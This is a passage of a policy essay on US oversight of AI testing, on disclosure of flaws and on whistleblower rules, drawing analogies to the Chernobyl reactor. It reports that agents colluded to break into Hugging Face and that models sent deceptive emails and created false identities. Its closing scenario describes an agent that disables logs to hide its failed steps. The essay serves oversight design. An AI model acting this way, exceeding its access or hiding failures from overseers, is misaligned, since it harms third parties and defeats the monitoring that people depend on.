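| Officials told it to stop publishing model reviews | Unnamed sources; no assessment of an American model since |
| Two White House officials help to manage it | An unnamed senior Commerce official |
| Three senior officials would move to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
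| Officials there now report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former government officials |

The October and November accounts support each other because their sources had different motives. The White House official was defending a plan, while the former officials were worried about the result. It is less clear whether the three officials have moved, or what "informally" means in practice. An informal chain of command would leave outsiders little to examine, since a White House adviser could ask for a finding to be softened without issuing a formal instruction.

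In the same month as the reported plan, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. This gave another security official influence over AI, alongside the NSA director and Cairncross. Unlike the Soviet weapons ministry, the White House does not build the technology it oversees, but it has a large political stake in the industry's success.

### The review framework

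On 4 August, White House staff met AI companies to go over the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order had not required the White House to publish them.

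What is known about the contents therefore comes mostly from anonymous accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected several of them:

- The framework applies to closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. One of her sources said that neither condition had a clear definition.
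- Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail.
- "Trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, but outsiders do not know who they are.

Axios expected the rules to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and insider risk. It also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff would have limited access to its model, though "employees" could also mean government employees.

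A reviewer who finds a serious fault in a nearly finished model has at most 30 days before launch, which may be enough to add a filter but probably not to retrain a large model. The company may also have already made promises to customers about the launch. Soviet officials approved Chernobyl's second stage under similar pressure, when they had already committed themselves to the reactor.

A review shortly before release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is developing a model or using it internally, as happened in several of that summer's incidents.

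### The summer's incidents and the duty to report them

In July 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's security researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. This grew into a kind of message board, where they shared partial attacks and divided up the work. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, put the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

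Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents too. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a test because an outside company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment. The model then found a security hole in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on an incident in its own testing. As Nolan recounts, the institute had deliberately given models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating false identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute warned that these actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. The report is good evidence that a government can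 test American models and still tell the public when something goes badly wrong.

The White House's response was mostly private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the August talks as work on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Trump had ordered the framework before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it was not simply a reaction to the incidents. The rules for secure storage and logged access would help protect a model from thieves but would do less to stop a company's own agents from attacking someone else during a test.

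American officials had discussed incident reporting before the summer. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a workshop on 14 May, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body. A duty to report therefore requires someone to designate that body and decide which incidents qualify.

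Neither Axios nor Nolan mentions a duty to report incidents to the White House among the framework's terms. The unpublished text may contain one, but the framework is voluntary, so a company could presumably avoid the duty by not joining. Companies can also ignore CAISSI's later guidance on incidents.

In practice, at least one safety concern went to an official who seemed likely to listen. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised concerns about safety issues at Anthropic with Bessent, the treasury secretary. He does not directly oversee AI testing, but one source said that private companies trusted him. An informal route like this can be fast, but it is much less useful to a small company or an engineer who doesn't know anyone in the cabinet.

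Some in Washington saw no reason to regulate more heavily after the incidents. An official named Alm told Cybersecurity Dive that AI carried "substantial risks", but that the administration did not want bureaucrats to define the field when even the smartest people did not know where it was going. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to avoid detailed rules, but it also means people need more test results, so it is a poor reason to publish less.

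### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". In early November, the AP noted that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, is not among them. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

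Outside auditors are better than tests that companies run themselves, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Just before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that claims about AI safety already relied entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they had selected. An auditor should be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the MAX for the FAA, because it has other clients. But an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company, and the deadlines do not determine who else will read the findings.

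### Who gets to see the findings

| Finding or document | Who sees it | Who has no assured access |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's published assessments of Chinese models | Everyone | Nobody is excluded |
| CAISSI's tests of unreleased American models | The centre, other agencies and presumably the developer | Users, other developers, outside researchers and Congress |
| Classified tests of hacking ability | The agencies in charge | Developers and researchers, unless the NSA director agrees |
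| The review framework | Participating companies | The public, companies outside the process and allied governments |
| Incidents inside companies | The company, and anyone it decides to tell | Users and other developers |
| Companies' own safety reports | Everyone | Nobody, but the company chooses the contents |

If CAISI found that a common training method made models deceptive, every company using the method would need to know. The developer of the tested model might prefer not to tell its competitors, and without published reports the centre would have to contact each of them privately. The 1984 letter about the control rods at least went to all the RBMK stations on NIKIET's list.

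The Freedom of Information Act applies to CAISI, as it did to the AEC, but it exempts classified records and confidential business information. Much of what the centre learns about unreleased models probably falls under one of those exemptions.

### The case for confidentiality

Published test results can help attackers. A full record of a safeguard test would include the requests that got past the safeguards, and anyone could copy them before the developer fixed the problem. Criminals could learn even from a short summary which model was worth trying. Budd, who wanted the reports to resume, agreed that adversaries might steal American models or manipulate them through malicious instructions and poisoned data.

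Secret questions also make tests better, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. CAISI has had to deal with models that cheat, and NIST features an article on the subject from the centre's research blog. This is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not necessarily the scores.

Companies voluntarily let CAISI test their models, and they might stop if it published embarrassing results or trade secrets. The centre may therefore have to agree to confidentiality to test the models at all. This dependence also gives the companies influence over the centre, which will be tempted to publish little to keep its access.

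Closeness to the White House also has advantages. Some people told the AP that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The think tank IFP has recommended that Congress give the centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and let it advise senior officials directly. The RBMK record gives some support for direct access, since nobody with authority turned NIKIET's proposed rod limit into a rule. A tester who could go straight to the president's advisers would have a better chance of getting someone to act.

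### The case against

Those advisers could also suppress the finding. Critics told the AP that the administration might politicise decisions affecting cybersecurity and biological weapons, and alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. They had no example of this. However, the removal of Burns suggests that politics already affects who runs the centre, and the reported halt to publication would make it harder for outsiders to notice an altered finding.

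People with otherwise different aims have objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours stronger rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries that regulation will be arbitrary and burdensome, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman with a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency in charge.

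The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers avoid a review, but smaller developers object that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Nolan's sources were unsure whether a company with an open-weight model could ask for a review. The omission is also odd on security grounds, because the Chinese models that worry US officials most are open-weight.

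A Semafor columnist compared the framework with drug approval and car safety tests, which nobody would trust if the methods were secret. But he doubted that the government had much to hide yet. He may be right, since the key terms reportedly had no clear definitions in August and CAISSI is very small. If so, publication would still show Congress and outside researchers how little testing was going on.

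The security argument is strongest for attack methods and for faults that a developer has not yet fixed. It is much weaker for general test results on models already on sale. The centre could publish those results without the dangerous details, much as it did for GLM-5.2 within about a month of the model's release.

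## How flaws could be reported in a government-run AI project

The US government currently tests AI models that private companies build. If it built the models itself, or directed the companies that did, it would also hold the findings about their flaws and decide who could see them. Soviet ministries were in that position with the RBMK. A plan for a government-run AI project therefore needs a way to report flaws that officials who want the project to succeed can't block.

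### Forms the project could take

A government could own the project outright, hire companies to do the work, or compel them to do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers an American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of materials and services and make companies accept defence contracts. Officials might use the Act to reserve the necessary computing power for one project, which would stop its rivals without nationalising them. It is debatable whether they could do this in practice without Congress or the courts.

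The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One argument for state control is security, because the think tank RAND found that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights. Another advantage, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that a single project could set one threshold for stopping work, without the fear that a less careful American company would overtake it. She takes no position on whether the project would be a good idea.

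Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue against it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the capacity to halt AI development worldwide. Their scenario draws on descriptions by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They compare a national project with today's lightly regulated private development:

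| Risk | National project | Private development, lightly regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. But Barnett and Scher do not expect state control to help prevent a loss of control over AI, the risk most like a reactor accident. They also ask how a project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous, which depends partly on whether its leaders would hear of the flaws.

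### Reporting triggers and emergency messages

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, after interviews with experts, and four of them concern what happens to knowledge of a danger.

Technical teams would report on a model at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. They would also report whenever its effective compute grew by a set factor, and whenever it showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. (Effective compute is the processing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.) In the companies' own frameworks at the time, OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a 10,000-fold increase, those factors would produce very different numbers of reports:

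2^13 = 8,192, so 13 reports; 4^6 = 4,096, so 6; 6^5 = 7,776, so 5

More reports would not have helped much with the RBMK's control rods, because physicists found and reported the rods' effect promptly. Regular tests might have helped more with the void coefficient, which grew as the fuel burned. But a list of known dangers leaves out the ones nobody has thought of, and the Soviet engineers had never measured the void coefficient below half power.

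For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to the most detailed public description, from 1979, any official could write a message but only the NSA could send it. An AI project that copied this system would need a rule against the NSA withholding messages.

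Officials had more than two years to act before the Chernobyl accident, so speed was not the problem. Sending everyone the same message might have helped. Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list for NIKIET's reassuring letter of February 1984, but there is no evidence that he received the Kurchatov Institute's more worried letter of December 1983. If he had seen both, he could have asked why the institutes disagreed.

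### Would a dissent channel have forced an answer?

Some American agencies have formal channels for employees who disagree with a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of the disagreement from those that must resolve it, and recommends the second kind. Her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions". Three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, review the case, and the employee can appeal their decision. In the AI project, someone else could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

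A dissent channel would probably not have forced an answer to the 1984 letter by itself, because the letter set out NIKIET's official position and such a channel only works once somebody objects. A physicist at the Kurchatov Institute could have objected that NIKIET had not carried out the wider analysis his institute wanted. A panel would then have had to decide whether NIKIET should do it.

The panel would also have needed members who understood the RBMK but had no stake in it, and most people who understood the reactor worked for the two institutes. An AI project could have the same difficulty, because it might hire most of the leading laboratories' staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for experts at independent evaluators such as METR, and at CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called. The centre's staff, though outside the project, would still work for the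 government that ran it.

### Who could stop the work

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run, much as any worker at Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order. That person would avoid contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever ordered the pause would then have to justify it, perhaps within an hour, and the board and a senior official would hear of any credible threat a few hours later. Since a saboteur could abuse this power, she also describes a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

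The operators at Chernobyl already had a stop button, but they did not know why they might need to stop, or that the button itself was dangerous. A right to pause would have been more useful to the physicists who saw the rods add reactivity during the startup of the fourth reactor at the end of 1983, though they might not have used it because the effect was only a few hundredths of β.

Under the proposal, a longer pause needs approval from more senior people, but resuming work also needs the board's approval. The project would have to settle in advance what happens if the board has not decided. The RBMKs kept running while nobody decided what to do about the control rods, so continuing the pause until the board votes to end it would be safer.

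### A board with binding authority

The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. It would vote at fixed checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model for research, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

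Hastings-Woodhouse borrows parts of this proposal from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The board has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may come from one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them.

If the board had adopted the rod limit in NIKIET's 1984 letter as a recommendation, even that weaker duty would have forced the Ministry of Power to accept or reject it. A board with binding authority could have imposed the limit. But the limit would have allowed an ORM of only 3 to 5 rods, so enforcing it alone would not have made the reactor safe. The board would also have had to ask whether the rods could shut down the reactor at every permitted ORM.

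The Soviet regulations of 1974 already required such proofs, but officials approved Chernobyl's second stage without them. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, a missing proof should stop the project, because the board must vote before work can continue. However, she doubts anyone can yet produce a complete safety case for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that had started the project to beat a rival would find pauses hard to accept. It could appoint less demanding board members, especially since experts disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk.

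### Separate audit and risk monitoring

The proposal gives audit and risk monitoring to separate teams. Auditors would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether its methods worked. They could serve as the office of a special inspector general, with the legal power to demand records and receive complaints. At every checkpoint, the monitoring team would estimate the probability of each possible disaster, but it would not make decisions about the project.

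The reason for separating risk assessment from risk management is that people who manage a risk have to weigh it against other goals, which can distort their estimate of its size. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council made this point but advised against fully separating the staff because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers separate staff because the stakes are so high.

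NIKIET assessed the danger from the rods and would also have had to redesign them. A separate team would have had less reason to be reassuring, and might have asked how the rods performed at an ORM of 15 or 7. The computer models needed for a good answer barely existed before the accident, so the team might have had to report that nobody knew. That would still have been more useful to a power station than Cherkashov's assurance that this was "a known phenomenon".

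But a team that estimates probabilities can also falsely reassure people. Before his team's analysis, Norman Rasmussen gave the AEC a far lower estimate for core-melt accidents than he did afterward. An AI board would need to see how the team reached its number and how much its members disagreed.

Most of these channels lead upwards, to the board, the president's officials and internal teams. The main route to the public is the inspector general. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general would report to Congress twice a year, and the public would see the reports within 60 days, without the parts that could harm national security. No comparable process would ensure that a model's users heard about a flaw in it.

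### Existing rules for software flaws

Governments already have rules about who learns of flaws in ordinary software. In the United States, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw can tell the software's maker or keep it secret for use in spying and cyberattacks. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, is a procedure for choosing between these options.

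The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other participating agencies within one business day. Those agencies have five business days to claim an interest in it. If they disagree about whether to disclose it, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is to American intelligence. If they choose disclosure, the charter's goal is to get the information to the maker within seven business days.

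The deadlines would be worth copying, since no Soviet official had a deadline for answering the 1984 letter. But the process is otherwise poorly suited to AI defects. The charter excludes some problems that do not involve a break-in, such as the misuse of a product's existing features, so a model that lies about its work might not qualify. In a government-run project, the government would also be the maker, so telling the maker would achieve nothing new, and the process does not separately guarantee that users are told.

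China's rule, in force since September 2021, requires companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. They must also fix the flaws promptly and, if affected users need to install an update, tell them about the risk. People who find a flaw generally may not publish it before a fix is ready, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

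In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used worldwide, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

A similar rule for AI defects would make it harder for a laboratory to hide a problem from the state. It would not have helped much with the RBMK, because NIKIET belonged to the weapons ministry and the ministry's own institutes had discovered the flaw. The duty to inform users is more relevant. The ban on telling foreigners could be harmful if foreign laboratories' models had the same defect. The rule also gives the state early knowledge of flaws that its own hackers could exploit, a concern Microsoft raised in 2022.

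### The legal position of staff who disclose flaws

If the official channels fail, an engineer may want to tell someone else. In the United States, the law's protection depends partly on who employs the engineer:

- Most federal employees can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Intelligence agencies have separate rules.
- Contractors' employees have similar protection under a defence law of 2013, which Congress made permanent in 2016. It does not cover contracts with intelligence agencies, which again have their own rules.
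- Employees of private companies have no general federal protection for warnings about dangerous but legal AI.

An engineer's rights could therefore depend on the form a government-run project takes. Someone who moved from a private laboratory to a Defense Department contract might gain protection, but their legal position would be different if the NSA ran the project. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is "untested" whether existing laws protect people who use a dissent channel.

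Classified flaws are harder to disclose. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect an employee who gives classified information to the public, but the employee can take it to an inspector general. For intelligence staff, a 1998 law gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has 7 days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence missed the 7-day deadline by about three weeks for a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Even if a complaint reaches Congress, the people using the system may not learn of the flaw.

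*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains the proposals to protect private employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. Both versions would protect an employee who reported what they reasonably believed was a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law.

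Hastings-Woodhouse is less comfortable with the phrase "substantial and specific", because experts disagree so much about AI's dangers that an employee might struggle to prove one. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues reply, in effect, that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The RBMK rods suggest her concern is justified. In 1984 an engineer could have described the defect specifically, but the measured effect was only 0.03β. Showing that the danger was substantial would have required the analysis that nobody had done.

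California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private laboratories have trouble with internal warnings too. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

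In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. The company said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say publicly what they had done.

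The researchers deny this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the way OpenAI had discussed the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

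The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff send to outsiders, even to an invited investigator, since a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee could not be sure where his authorised work ended and misconduct began. Such uncertainty discourages people from reporting flaws, even if a particular dismissal was fair. A government project could reduce this uncertainty by giving its evaluators a written right to see specified records and question staff in private.

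Grassley's bill might not have covered these conversations, because it mainly covers reports to the government and inside the company, and METR is a private nonprofit. In a government-run project, an engineer who shared classified details with an evaluator not authorized to see them could be prosecuted, not just dismissed.

### Three bills on disclosure and evaluation

Some in Washington are dissatisfied with the voluntary arrangements of 2026. In September a coalition that included ARI told Senate leaders that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" and asked for mandatory independent evaluations.

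*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
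| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
| Reporting and disclosure | Incident reports and model cards, in the July version | Schiff wants independent monitors to report risks | Incident reports and more transparency from developers |

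The July version of FRONTIER, which Trahan has since revised, required independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Schiff explained his support for monitors in a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. SAFE AI would enforce its rules with civil penalties, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

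SAFE AI probably offers the best chance of finding a flaw in a private company's model. Its evaluators would work inside the company and test models before staff used them and before release. That would cover incidents like the summer's, which happened during testing. Independent organisations may be easier for a company to influence, especially if it chooses and pays them.

Government evaluators are independent of OpenAI, but in a government-run project they would share an employer with the project's managers, much as the Soviet regulator did if it was still part of the weapons ministry in 1975. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous model under SAFE AI, but would have to oppose the president's own project to do so. An outside organisation with security clearances might therefore be the better evaluator, if the project could not dismiss it.

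SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability would give a company a financial reason to fix flaws, though it may also make lawyers nervous about written records of them. Liability would be a weaker incentive for a government-run project, because people can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to be sued.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

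### Where the reactor comparison is weak

An engineer can express a void coefficient as a single positive or negative number, but many AI defects can't be expressed this way. A model may behave well in a thousand conversations and badly in the next because of the wording of a request or something earlier in its input. It may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas measuring a reactor's void coefficient doesn't change it.

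The RBMK's void coefficient and the effect of its control rods both depended on the state of the core, but the 1983 tests covered only a new core. AI testers make a similar mistake if they test a model only in short conversations and then release it as an agent that works for days.

The real disadvantage for AI testers is that they have no equivalent of reactor physics. The Kurchatov Institute could reason from a few measurements to a dangerous state that nobody had seen. AI researchers often have to wait until a failure appears, and a rare one can escape a large test. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent trials is:

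(9,999/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

A model that fails on one task in 10,000 would fail about 100 times a day if people gave it a million tasks daily. A rule that required reports only of established defects would usually miss this flaw, so staff would need to be able to report a single strange result.

Publishing a flaw is also riskier for AI than it was for the RBMK. Outsiders who read about the reactor's control rods could not operate them, but someone who reads how to defeat a model's safeguards can try the method the same day. This is a reason to keep the method secret, but the flaw's existence can still be disclosed, and knowing about it is often enough for users to protect themselves.

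AI models are easier to repair than reactors. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, whereas the Soviet authorities had to alter fifteen reactors. This does not work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A quick change may also suppress the visible behaviour without removing its cause, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can teach a model to deceive. The developer can also repair a model without telling users, who may then never learn that its earlier work was unreliable.

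### One flaw from discovery to users

Suppose a government-run project has built an AI agent that several departments use to maintain their software. During long tasks it occasionally switches off a computer's activity log, hides a failed step, and switches the log back on. A tester employed by a contractor sees this in 3 of 2,000 runs. Her discovery could stop at any of these points:

1. **Detection.** If she had tried only 200 runs, she would have had about a 74% chance of missing the flaw (0.9985^200 ≈ 0.74). The gaps in the log make it harder to see even when it happens.
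2. **Interpretation.** Her manager may decide that the agent is merely restarting the log, as some software does. A rule that unexplained behaviour goes to the risk team would take this decision out of his hands.
3. **Reporting.** The behaviour may not be on the project's list of dangerous abilities, in which case no report is due until the end of the quarter. She could use the dissent channel, if it is open to contractors and she trusts it to protect her.
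4. **Measurement.** The rate looks tiny until the risk team multiplies it by use. At 40,000 long tasks a day, the agent would hide about 60 failures daily (40,000 × 0.0015). If the team has no access to the departments' figures, it cannot do this calculation.
5. **Decision.** The board may postpone a vote because the departments depend on the agent. The delay does no harm if the agent loses its control over logs in the meantime, but it could be very dangerous if the agent keeps working as before.
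6. **Secrecy.** Intelligence officials may suspect that a foreign model has the same flaw and want to exploit it. They could classify the finding, and the tester could then lawfully take it only to people authorised to receive it, such as an inspector general.
7. **Repair.** Engineers may block the command that stops the log, and the agent may start hiding failures in another way. Somebody other than the engineers who wrote the fix needs to test for that.
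8. **Notice.** The project may send a calm letter to the head of each department, as NIKIET did to the power stations. The technicians who use the agent need to receive it themselves, with the dates of the affected work, because the repair does not restore the missing entries and they will have to check the old jobs again.
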